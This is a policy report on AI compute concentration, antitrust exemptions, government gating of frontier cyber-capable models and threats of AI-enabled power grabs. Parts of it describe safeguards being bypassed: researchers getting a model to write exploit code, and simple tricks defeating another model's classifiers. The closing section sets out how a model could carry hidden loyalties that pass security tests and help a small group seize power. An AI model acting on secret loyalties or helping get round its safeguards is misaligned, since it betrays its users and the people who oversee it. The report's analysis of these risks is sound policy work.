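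These rules were about security, and neither would have reduced how much computing power a large owner holds. Reports could still help competition authorities by showing them how many large clusters exist and which are for rent. Outsiders currently have to estimate this from leaked memos and company accounts. But customer checks could harm competition. If Anthropic rents chips from Google and Google must check Anthropic's large training runs, Google learns when a competitor is building its next model. To avoid this, Anthropic could report directly to the regulator. Small cloud providers would also find the paperwork harder to afford than Amazon would, so a rule with no minimum size would favour the largest providers.

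### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The revised rules of October 2023 define "powerful" mainly by a score, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The rules also apply to chips made abroad with American technology, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan.

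The US government can refuse an export licence for chips or attach conditions to it, and it has changed its policy several times. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same performance score as the H100 but more memory, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Export controls cannot easily stop smuggling, and they generally let Chinese companies rent chips located in other countries.

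Of all these tools, export controls have the clearest effect on who holds the world's computing power, but they do not distribute it more widely. They reduce China's share, and scarce chips that cannot go to China go to other buyers, most of them American. The controls are only one cause of the rising American share, since American companies would have bought most of the chips anyway. They may eventually make chip design less concentrated, because they give Huawei a large home market in which its strongest competitor cannot sell freely.

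Such controls can favour large owners of computing power. In January 2025, for example, the Biden administration issued its "AI diffusion" framework, which covered chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. It would have limited most countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, unless a buyer obtained special permission. Large American cloud companies could apply for a general permit to exceed this limit if they kept at least 75% of their AI compute in the United States and its close allies. The easiest way for Poland or India to get more computing power would thus have been to rent it from one of these companies. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

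### The request for an antitrust exemption

Competition has so far looked like the remedy, but in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, argued that there could be too much of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, and asked for an exemption from the usual bans on cooperation between competitors, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

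The most important ban is in the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking about their effects. They judge most others under a *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If two developers test each other's models for dangerous abilities, a court would very likely apply the rule of reason and find little harm. An agreement to release weaker models or delay releases looks much more like an agreement to produce less.

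A safety motive may not be enough to defend an agreement between competitors under US antitrust law, as a 1978 Supreme Court case shows. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument. Congress had decided in favour of competition, so an industry could not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

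*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would not wait for an exemption, and that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI before anyone had granted one. The consumers claim that the alleged coordination could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint's reliance on the companies' public statements is a weakness, because the consumers have to prove an agreement, and several executives can favour the same policy without having made one. But the case supports Amodei's point, since companies that merely discuss a slowdown in public now have to pay lawyers to defend them.

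### The case for an exemption

Suppose two AI developers can each slow down or keep racing. If both slow down, each values the outcome at 3. If both race, the greater danger lowers that value to 1. If only one slows down, it loses its customers to the other and gets 0, while the other gets 4. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. An enforceable agreement could get both to 3. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare describes the AI race as this kind of problem and uses it to explain why a 2023 open letter calling for a pause achieved so little.

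The same numbers also describe a cartel. Two cement companies would each prefer that both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. The numbers cover only the two companies, not the effects on everyone else. A cement cartel makes outsiders pay more, while an AI slowdown may spare them a disaster, or may only make them wait longer for better medicine and pay more for older models. It could also do all of these at once. Whether to permit a slowdown depends on how large the danger is, and competition authorities have no particular skill in judging that.

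The case for an exemption with a narrower purpose is stronger. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) covers joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources, and argues that fear of an investigation can deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Another Lawfare analysis proposes a *safe harbour*, a written list of activities that authorities will not punish, modelled on the exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. This would protect two laboratories that warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but would not cover an agreement to delay the next model.

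Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, before Amodei's essay made the subject widely known.

### "Moat-digging" and the alternatives

After AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, the Trump administration called the effort "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said he was giving a personal opinion, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Regulation would keep newcomers out, and the exemption would let existing companies stop competing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that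 Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself.

The suspicion is reasonable, but a slowdown is an odd way to keep out competitors. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind, and their developers would not be party to the agreement. If the leading American developers stopped advancing for a year, they would lose their lead. The agreement would protect them only if it came with rules that also held back everyone else, which is the combination that worries Ferguson. A pact that left out China's developers would fail both as a safety measure and as a cartel, because those developers could keep advancing.

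Few antitrust specialists want a formal antitrust exemption for cooperation on AI safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of specialists with differing political views, and the most common answer was that ordinary law can handle genuine safety cooperation, but that guidance would help. Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to sue, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. One respondent said industries had long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, warned that if officials may excuse a loss of competition for the sake of safety, they will soon hear many other excuses. A third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the big developers had already shown they would not protect the public on their own.

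Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, likewise thinks that companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The US Defense Production Act already provides something close to what Amodei wants. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement sponsored and supervised by the government. The government used this in 2020 to coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment. Officials attend the meetings and can end the agreement, which answers part of Karpf's question about who should be in charge. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are harsher and call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they too accept that the companies will hold safety talks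 and want to decide how to structure them.

Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's competition chief said competition reduces the risks of AI, while a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them. Competition lets customers leave a developer they consider careless, but it gives much less protection to people who are not customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

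A law that slowed every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute have not made a private agreement, and American law allows competitors to lobby together for such a statute. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, moved towards this approach by proposing principles for legislation on frontier AI. Both a law and a supervised agreement would need a way to detect cheating. A few large data centres are easier to monitor than thousands of small ones, so a government that wants to slow AI down has a reason to tolerate the concentration that its competition authority is trying to reduce.

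## Who decides who may use the most capable models?

In early 2026 the companies that built the most capable American models decided for themselves who could use them. By July the US government was taking part in those decisions, under rules it kept secret. The change began with models that are unusually good at finding security holes in software, because anyone who finds a hole can repair it or use it to break in.

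### Five forms of exclusivity

Access is most restricted when a developer keeps a model inside the company. Outsiders cannot use it at any price, and they may not know it exists until the developer announces something it has done. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had solved an old puzzle about *elliptic-curve cryptography*, a common way of protecting internet connections. Widely used American standards depend on a few "seed" numbers, which the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected a backdoor. People looking for the source of the seeds had followed an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. In under half an hour, the model worked out that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. Filippo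 Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

In the same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. Both results are harmless and anyone can check them. But the public knows about them because Anthropic chose to publish. A company that used such a model to design its next product would have no reason to announce it.

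With trusted access, only approved outsiders can use the model. The developer can choose them itself, or a government can approve the list. A customer may not notice the difference, since it signs the same contract and sends requests to the same servers either way. The difference matters when the developer wants to accept a customer and the government does not.

Limits by country depend on where a customer is or who owns it. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by Chinese companies. Limits by nationality apply to individual users, wherever they are. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if both people are in the same office in California. A limit of this kind would exclude a Canadian engineer in Seattle but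 not an American in Paris. Limits by nationality are much harder to apply, because a developer can see roughly where a request comes from but not the user's nationality.

Price is the mildest restriction on access. Suppose a hospital wants a model to read 10 million tokens of its software and write a million tokens of findings. At the April 2026 price of Anthropic's Mythos Preview ($25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written), this would have cost $375. With Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, it would have cost $16. Most hospitals can afford $375, but none could buy Mythos Preview without approval. Price becomes a serious barrier only when a search takes thousands of such runs. It can also affect how fast customers get answers, since Anthropic charges double for the fast mode of its current Mythos model.

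### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of *zero-day* vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. The company wanted defenders to repair them before attackers had a similar model. It gave access to eleven launch partners: the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

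All eleven launch partners are American. They were obvious choices for a defensive project because their software runs on an enormous number of computers. But they also include three of the five hyperscalers and the leading chip designer, so several companies that already controlled much of the world's compute got the best model early. Google was included even though it competes with Anthropic.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose each partner because a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The first 50 or so partners had by then found over 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of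 thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners, at most about one for every thousand that would need access. No law gave the others a right to the model, so they had no regulator to appeal to.

OpenAI ran a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. There too, the company chose the members, who often included large business customers.

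### The executive order of 2 June

American officials were already testing some models before release. In May the Department of Commerce announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) notes. On the day Glasswing expanded, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the following steps:

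1. The government measures a model's cyber abilities with a classified test. If they are above a threshold, the director of the NSA designates it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
3. The developer and the government may work together to select the "trusted partners" who get it next.

The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for model releases. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an earlier draft, also voluntary, would have given the government 90 days, and that the industry feared delays to its products. Press accounts attributed the opposition to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

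The most important change for access was that Anthropic and the government would choose partners together. Anthropic had consulted the government about Glasswing before, but now an official document gave the government a role in the selection. The document did not specify what would happen if the two disagreed.

### The ban on foreign users

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards, including small AI systems called *classifiers* that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few Glasswing partners.

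Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. The order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the order still allowed to use them.

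The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its own tests, Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond what other public models already posed. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can check only one side of the dispute.

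Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, its cloud supplier and a Glasswing partner. Amazon's research also led to the shutdown of Anthropic's best product. Nothing in the public record suggests that Amazon wanted this outcome.

### The G7 and "trusted partners"

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days after the ban. Delegates asked American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about letting a few "trusted partners" use the blocked models, according to three diplomatic sources cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). One source said the partners could be countries or companies.

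That choice would affect who controls access. If France were a trusted partner, the French government might be able to decide which of its hospitals and banks could use the models. If the partners were companies, the US government could admit a French aircraft manufacturer and refuse a French bank, and the French government would have no formal part in the decision. No European bank had Mythos at the time, and the EU was still asking for access so that it could study the model's effects.

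According to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), leaders at the summit talked about "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American companies, but knew they could not rely only on their own AI. The talks produced no published agreement settling who counts as a trusted partner.

### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone, but on 26 June it gave them only to a small group. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had asked for a limited start, and that OpenAI had told the government which partners were taking part. The company added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

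Press reports describe a larger role for the government. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI's wording is compatible with both accounts, because a company can share a list for information or for approval. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were deciding company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight."

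On the same day, the government allowed Anthropic to resume giving Mythos 5 to a limited group. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group contained over 100 American companies and federal agencies. For a few days, these organisations could use the stronger version, while nobody could use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

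OpenAI's restriction lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public release began on 9 July, after what Quartz (2026) calls the administration's approval. Altman said Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had taken part. Biology and coding were among the abilities that drew officials' attention, although the June order covers only cyber abilities.

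### The controls end, but foreign partners wait

The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to share information about misuse, and to set aside computing power for government tests.

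Mythos 5 was slower to return. At the end of June, only some American organisations had it back, and Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about the other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. The legal ban had ended by then, so it alone cannot explain why the foreign partners were still waiting. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration was keeping allies away from the most powerful models and that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. A foreign hospital or bank could therefore lose access to a model, as it could to rented computing power, and with models this has already happened once.

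### Gold Eagle, and what "voluntary" means

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order called for. Companies and agencies report flaws to it, and it checks them, decides which are most urgent and helps distribute fixes. The launch announcement by the White House (2026) does not mention any power to decide who gets access to a model.

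CNBC gave a quite different account that week, citing two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models (reprinted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Quartz, also citing CNBC, adds that Gold Eagle would be the central body for these decisions and that developers would need its consent before bringing partners into a launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists now required government approval. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, and the administration called participation voluntary.

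The reports about Gold Eagle are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all trace back to CNBC's anonymous sources. The evidence about June is much better, because OpenAI wrote that it had limited its release at the government's request, and Anthropic published its account of the directive the day it arrived. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes the approval of GPT-5.6 formalised government permission for public releases.

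Both sides could be telling the truth about the law. No published rule requires a developer to ask for approval, and the June order rules out interpreting it as such a requirement. But OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to shut down its two best models within hours. A developer can legally refuse such a request, but it knows what the Commerce Department could do in response. According to Bove, Anthropic had a further reason to cooperate because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products. OpenAI also had a reason to stay on good terms with the government, since it was discussing a possible government stake in the company.

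### A framework that few people have read

The White House finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline. The test and the thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is not classified, but that the White House kept it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August they met at the White House with Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and all agreed to the arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

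One part that did become known is that lower-cost "open" models would be exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. This spares small developers a review they could hardly afford, but it may not give them much certainty, because the thresholds are secret. A developer whose open-weight model improves every few months needs to know when the exemption ends. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text published. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

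Companies that wanted to use the models had a similar problem. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted-partner programme as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, and reports confusion about it outside the administration. If one insurer gets a new model a month before a competitor, the competitor cannot find out whether it failed a security check, applied to the wrong office or was never considered, or whether the first insurer was chosen for a good reason. There is good reason to keep the test classified, since publishing it could show attackers what the models can do, but that reason does not apply to the criteria for choosing an insurer.

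### Access in December 2026

Anyone can now buy a model with Mythos-level general abilities. Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is not, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The gap comes from tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's restrictions therefore apply mostly to using the model for cybersecurity and advanced biology.

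Organisations that need those abilities can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for security teams or the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. This is more open than the procedure in April, when Anthropic picked its partners. The hospital's search that cost $375 with Mythos Preview now costs $120 with Mythos 5.2. By default, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse, which some organisations with confidential records may be unable to accept.

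Anthropic presents these as its own programmes and does not mention government approval of individual customers. Officials may still see or influence the list, because the June order lets a developer and the government choose early partners together without telling anyone. The Commerce Department's use of export controls in June also remains a precedent for government intervention. Developers seem to run the routine approvals, while the government can intervene when a new model appears.

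### China's models

China's government exercises its control mainly at home. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules largely govern what content the services may produce, and they do not apply to research or to services unavailable to the public in China.

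Chinese developers have given users abroad much freer access to their models than American developers have. They publish the weights of many of their best models, so a bank in Milan or a university in Nairobi can download one without permission from the developer or from the Chinese or US government. Some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max of 2025. A government could stop future releases, but it could not take back copies that people already have.

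Such a model is a real but imperfect alternative for someone whom Washington has refused access. Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that led to the ban on Fable 5. But in cybersecurity, even a lag of a few months behind the closed models matters, because an attacker with the newer model can find flaws that the bank's older one has missed.

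## When is exclusive access to a model dangerous, and when is it justified?

A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders need more time. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find as many as possible, write fixes and get them onto every machine that runs the software. If both sides get the model on the same day, attackers can strike before most of that work is done. The best argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start. The independent developer Willison (2026) accepted this argument in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

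### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic (2026) announced its first Glasswing partners on 7 April. Their head start would end once attackers could download a comparable model and run it without monitoring. The first candidate for such a model was Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July.

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail by about four months in general ability would put K3 roughly level with the best closed models of March. In cyber tasks it was clearly weaker, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government institutes that test AI models. One test used 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The most capable models turned about 20 of them into *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine,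 while K3 managed none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The security research firm Irregular likewise found no verified solution by K3 on its hardest set of tasks, as reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

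GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is harder to assess. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's tests put it close to Mythos Preview at building *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026). In Anthropic's account of those tests, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in the hands of attackers. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells a competing product with stronger safeguards, and other measurements rate GLM-5.3 lower.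 Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counted from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, more than any earlier open model but fewer than the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

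The clearest match came in early November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that it performed about as well as the June model, Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 was modestly better on cyber benchmarks than the April model, Mythos Preview, so an open model had probably caught up with Mythos Preview too.

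| Open-weight model | Weights published | Time since 7 April | Compared with the Mythos models |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Kimi K3 | late July | 16 weeks | well behind |
| GLM-5.3 | around the end of August | 20 weeks | close at building exploits, weaker in long attacks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | early November | 30 weeks | level with Mythos 5 on three networks |

The first partners thus had a head start of 20 to 30 weeks, and the organisations that joined on 2 June had 12 to 22 weeks. Both figures hold only if attackers could not get similar capabilities elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, equalled Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks. The head start was shorter against an attacker who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards.

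### Did the head start help?

By late May the partners had found so many flaws that, Anthropic wrote, progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. A company that already knows of a thousand unrepaired flaws gains little from six more weeks of exclusive access unless it uses that time to hire engineers.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the restriction was needed. In early autumn he wrote that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for over a month, and there was little public evidence of new harm. An exploit is also only one step in an attack. Epoch's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer, but a criminal would still have to lure people to the page. A run of critical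 flaws that some called "Black October" followed, including one in the programming language PHP. Lambert still largely stands by his view, but says he is nervous about it.

The calm after GLM-5.3's release, however, is weak evidence about whether access to Mythos Preview needed to be restricted in April. By the end of August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to repair software for almost five months. An open release in August should have caused little damage whether that head start worked or was never needed, and there is no way to observe what would have happened in the spring without Glasswing. The restriction was probably a worthwhile precaution, because it was short and releasing the model too early would have been irreversible.

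### Who stays unpatched

Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in its software in May and publishes the repair in August. A large bank installs it within a week, but a small hospital updates its systems only in January and July. The hospital therefore remains exposed until January, two months after Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for anyone to download.

Until the hospital installs the repair, its release puts the hospital at greater risk. Attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out how to attack machines that lack the update. Security specialists call such an attack an *N-day exploit*, and building one used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. Without source code, it also built 8 exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, each of which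 gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could build some too when the company switched off their safeguards. The hospital still benefits from Glasswing, because otherwise a criminal might have found the flaw first and there would be no repair to install. But early access for software makers protects users only once they install the updates.

Organisations that write their own software gain even less, because no partner is checking their code. Z.ai used this to argue for its open release. Baptista and Chen report its claim that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. The claim serves Z.ai's business, but it has some support. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI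 caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An organisation under attack may have no time to apply for access to a restricted model, but it can use an open one without approval.

### Access as a reward

When access is valuable and scarce and the criteria for granting it are unpublished, governments and developers can also use it to reward loyalty. A government could process a friendly company's application first. A developer could favour customers that promise to buy more or that invest in it. Neither would have to refuse other applicants, because a two-month delay would often be enough to disadvantage them.

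No public evidence shows that either has happened with frontier models, but there is evidence from similar schemes. After the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, companies could apply for exemptions. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that officials were more likely to approve applications from companies that had donated to Republicans, who then held the presidency, and less likely to approve those from companies that had donated to Democrats. The same favouritism would be harder to detect with restricted models. Applicants for tariff exemptions knew that a procedure existed and could see who had received an exemption, but in the summer of 2026 a company that wanted a restricted model often did not know whether there was a procedure or who had been given access.

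### A lead that feeds itself

A developer that keeps its best model for its own staff can use it to build the next one. If the model makes research faster, the developer's next model speeds up research even more, and competitors who can only buy the previous generation fall further behind.

Some of the evidence for the first step is strong. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, and models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On this trend, a developer that keeps a model to itself for three months has a tool about twice as efficient as the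 one its rivals can buy.

The effect on research as a whole is much smaller. If half of a research project's time depends on how efficiently the laboratory experiments, and AI changes nothing in the other half, then with an efficiency of 2.3 the project takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 0.72 of its original time. With twice that efficiency, it takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.61. The developer with the exclusive model is then about 18% faster than its rival and gains roughly two weeks in three months. However good the model becomes at experiments, it can at most double the speed of the whole project in this example.

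The main question is therefore whether AI speeds up nearly every part of research or leaves a slow part that limits the rest, such as building data centres or waiting for long training runs. *TasteVal* covers only one important skill, so it cannot settle this. A developer that keeps a model secret also cannot sell it to pay for chips. So far no developer has pulled away from the others. But the public learns about internal models late, as with the Claude model that solved problems in cryptography and computer science in October, so outsiders might not see a growing lead.

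### Seizing power with AI

The most serious danger is that a small group uses AI to take over a state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) set out the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. It has four main premises:

1. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and these people can refuse.
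2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do most of their work.
3. Whoever controls such AI could make it obey orders that people would refuse.
4. A few people, such as the head of an AI company or of a government, could control the most capable AI.

If all four hold, a very small group could stage a coup even in an established democracy.

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. The first is *singular loyalty*. For example, a president could replace officers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the president, leaving nobody who could refuse. The second is *secret loyalties*, where an AI company's leaders train a model to serve them while it appears to serve its customers. Military robots running this model could pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. The third is *exclusive access* to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy,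 persuasion and hacking. A group that has these abilities while its opponents do not can gain power step by step, perhaps legally at first.

The first premise has good historical support. The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup gave up after three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. The second premise is a forecast. Current models can help with planning and hacking, but they cannot guard a ministry, and armies still consist mostly of people. This objection would be weaker if a military automated its weapons, or if a takeover relied on blackmail and emergency laws and needed few soldiers.

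The third premise can hold even though developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, because whoever runs a model can remove at least part of this protection. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, tested American models with the system-level safeguards switched off to compare them with Kimi K3. A company's leadership could do the same for a harmful purpose. Some employees would have to help or ignore it, which is a real obstacle as long as people do most of the engineering.

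The fourth premise is the weakest at present. Five American developers compete closely, and open models follow within months, so a plotter's opponents would have AI that is almost as good. That could change if one developer's lead compounded until the others no longer mattered, or if a government took control of access to all the leading models at once. The second possibility came to seem less far-fetched in the summer of 2026, when officials shut down two models within hours and then reportedly approved customers one by one. Those actions were far from a coup, and the officials cited a security concern. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a takeover that depends on abilities no model has yet.

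The argument does not imply that developers should publish everything, because an open release would give plotters the same tools. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems with several independent parties. A legislature, a court or a rival laboratory with the same model could notice an attempted takeover and resist it, even if the public had no access.

### Allies that depend on a few companies

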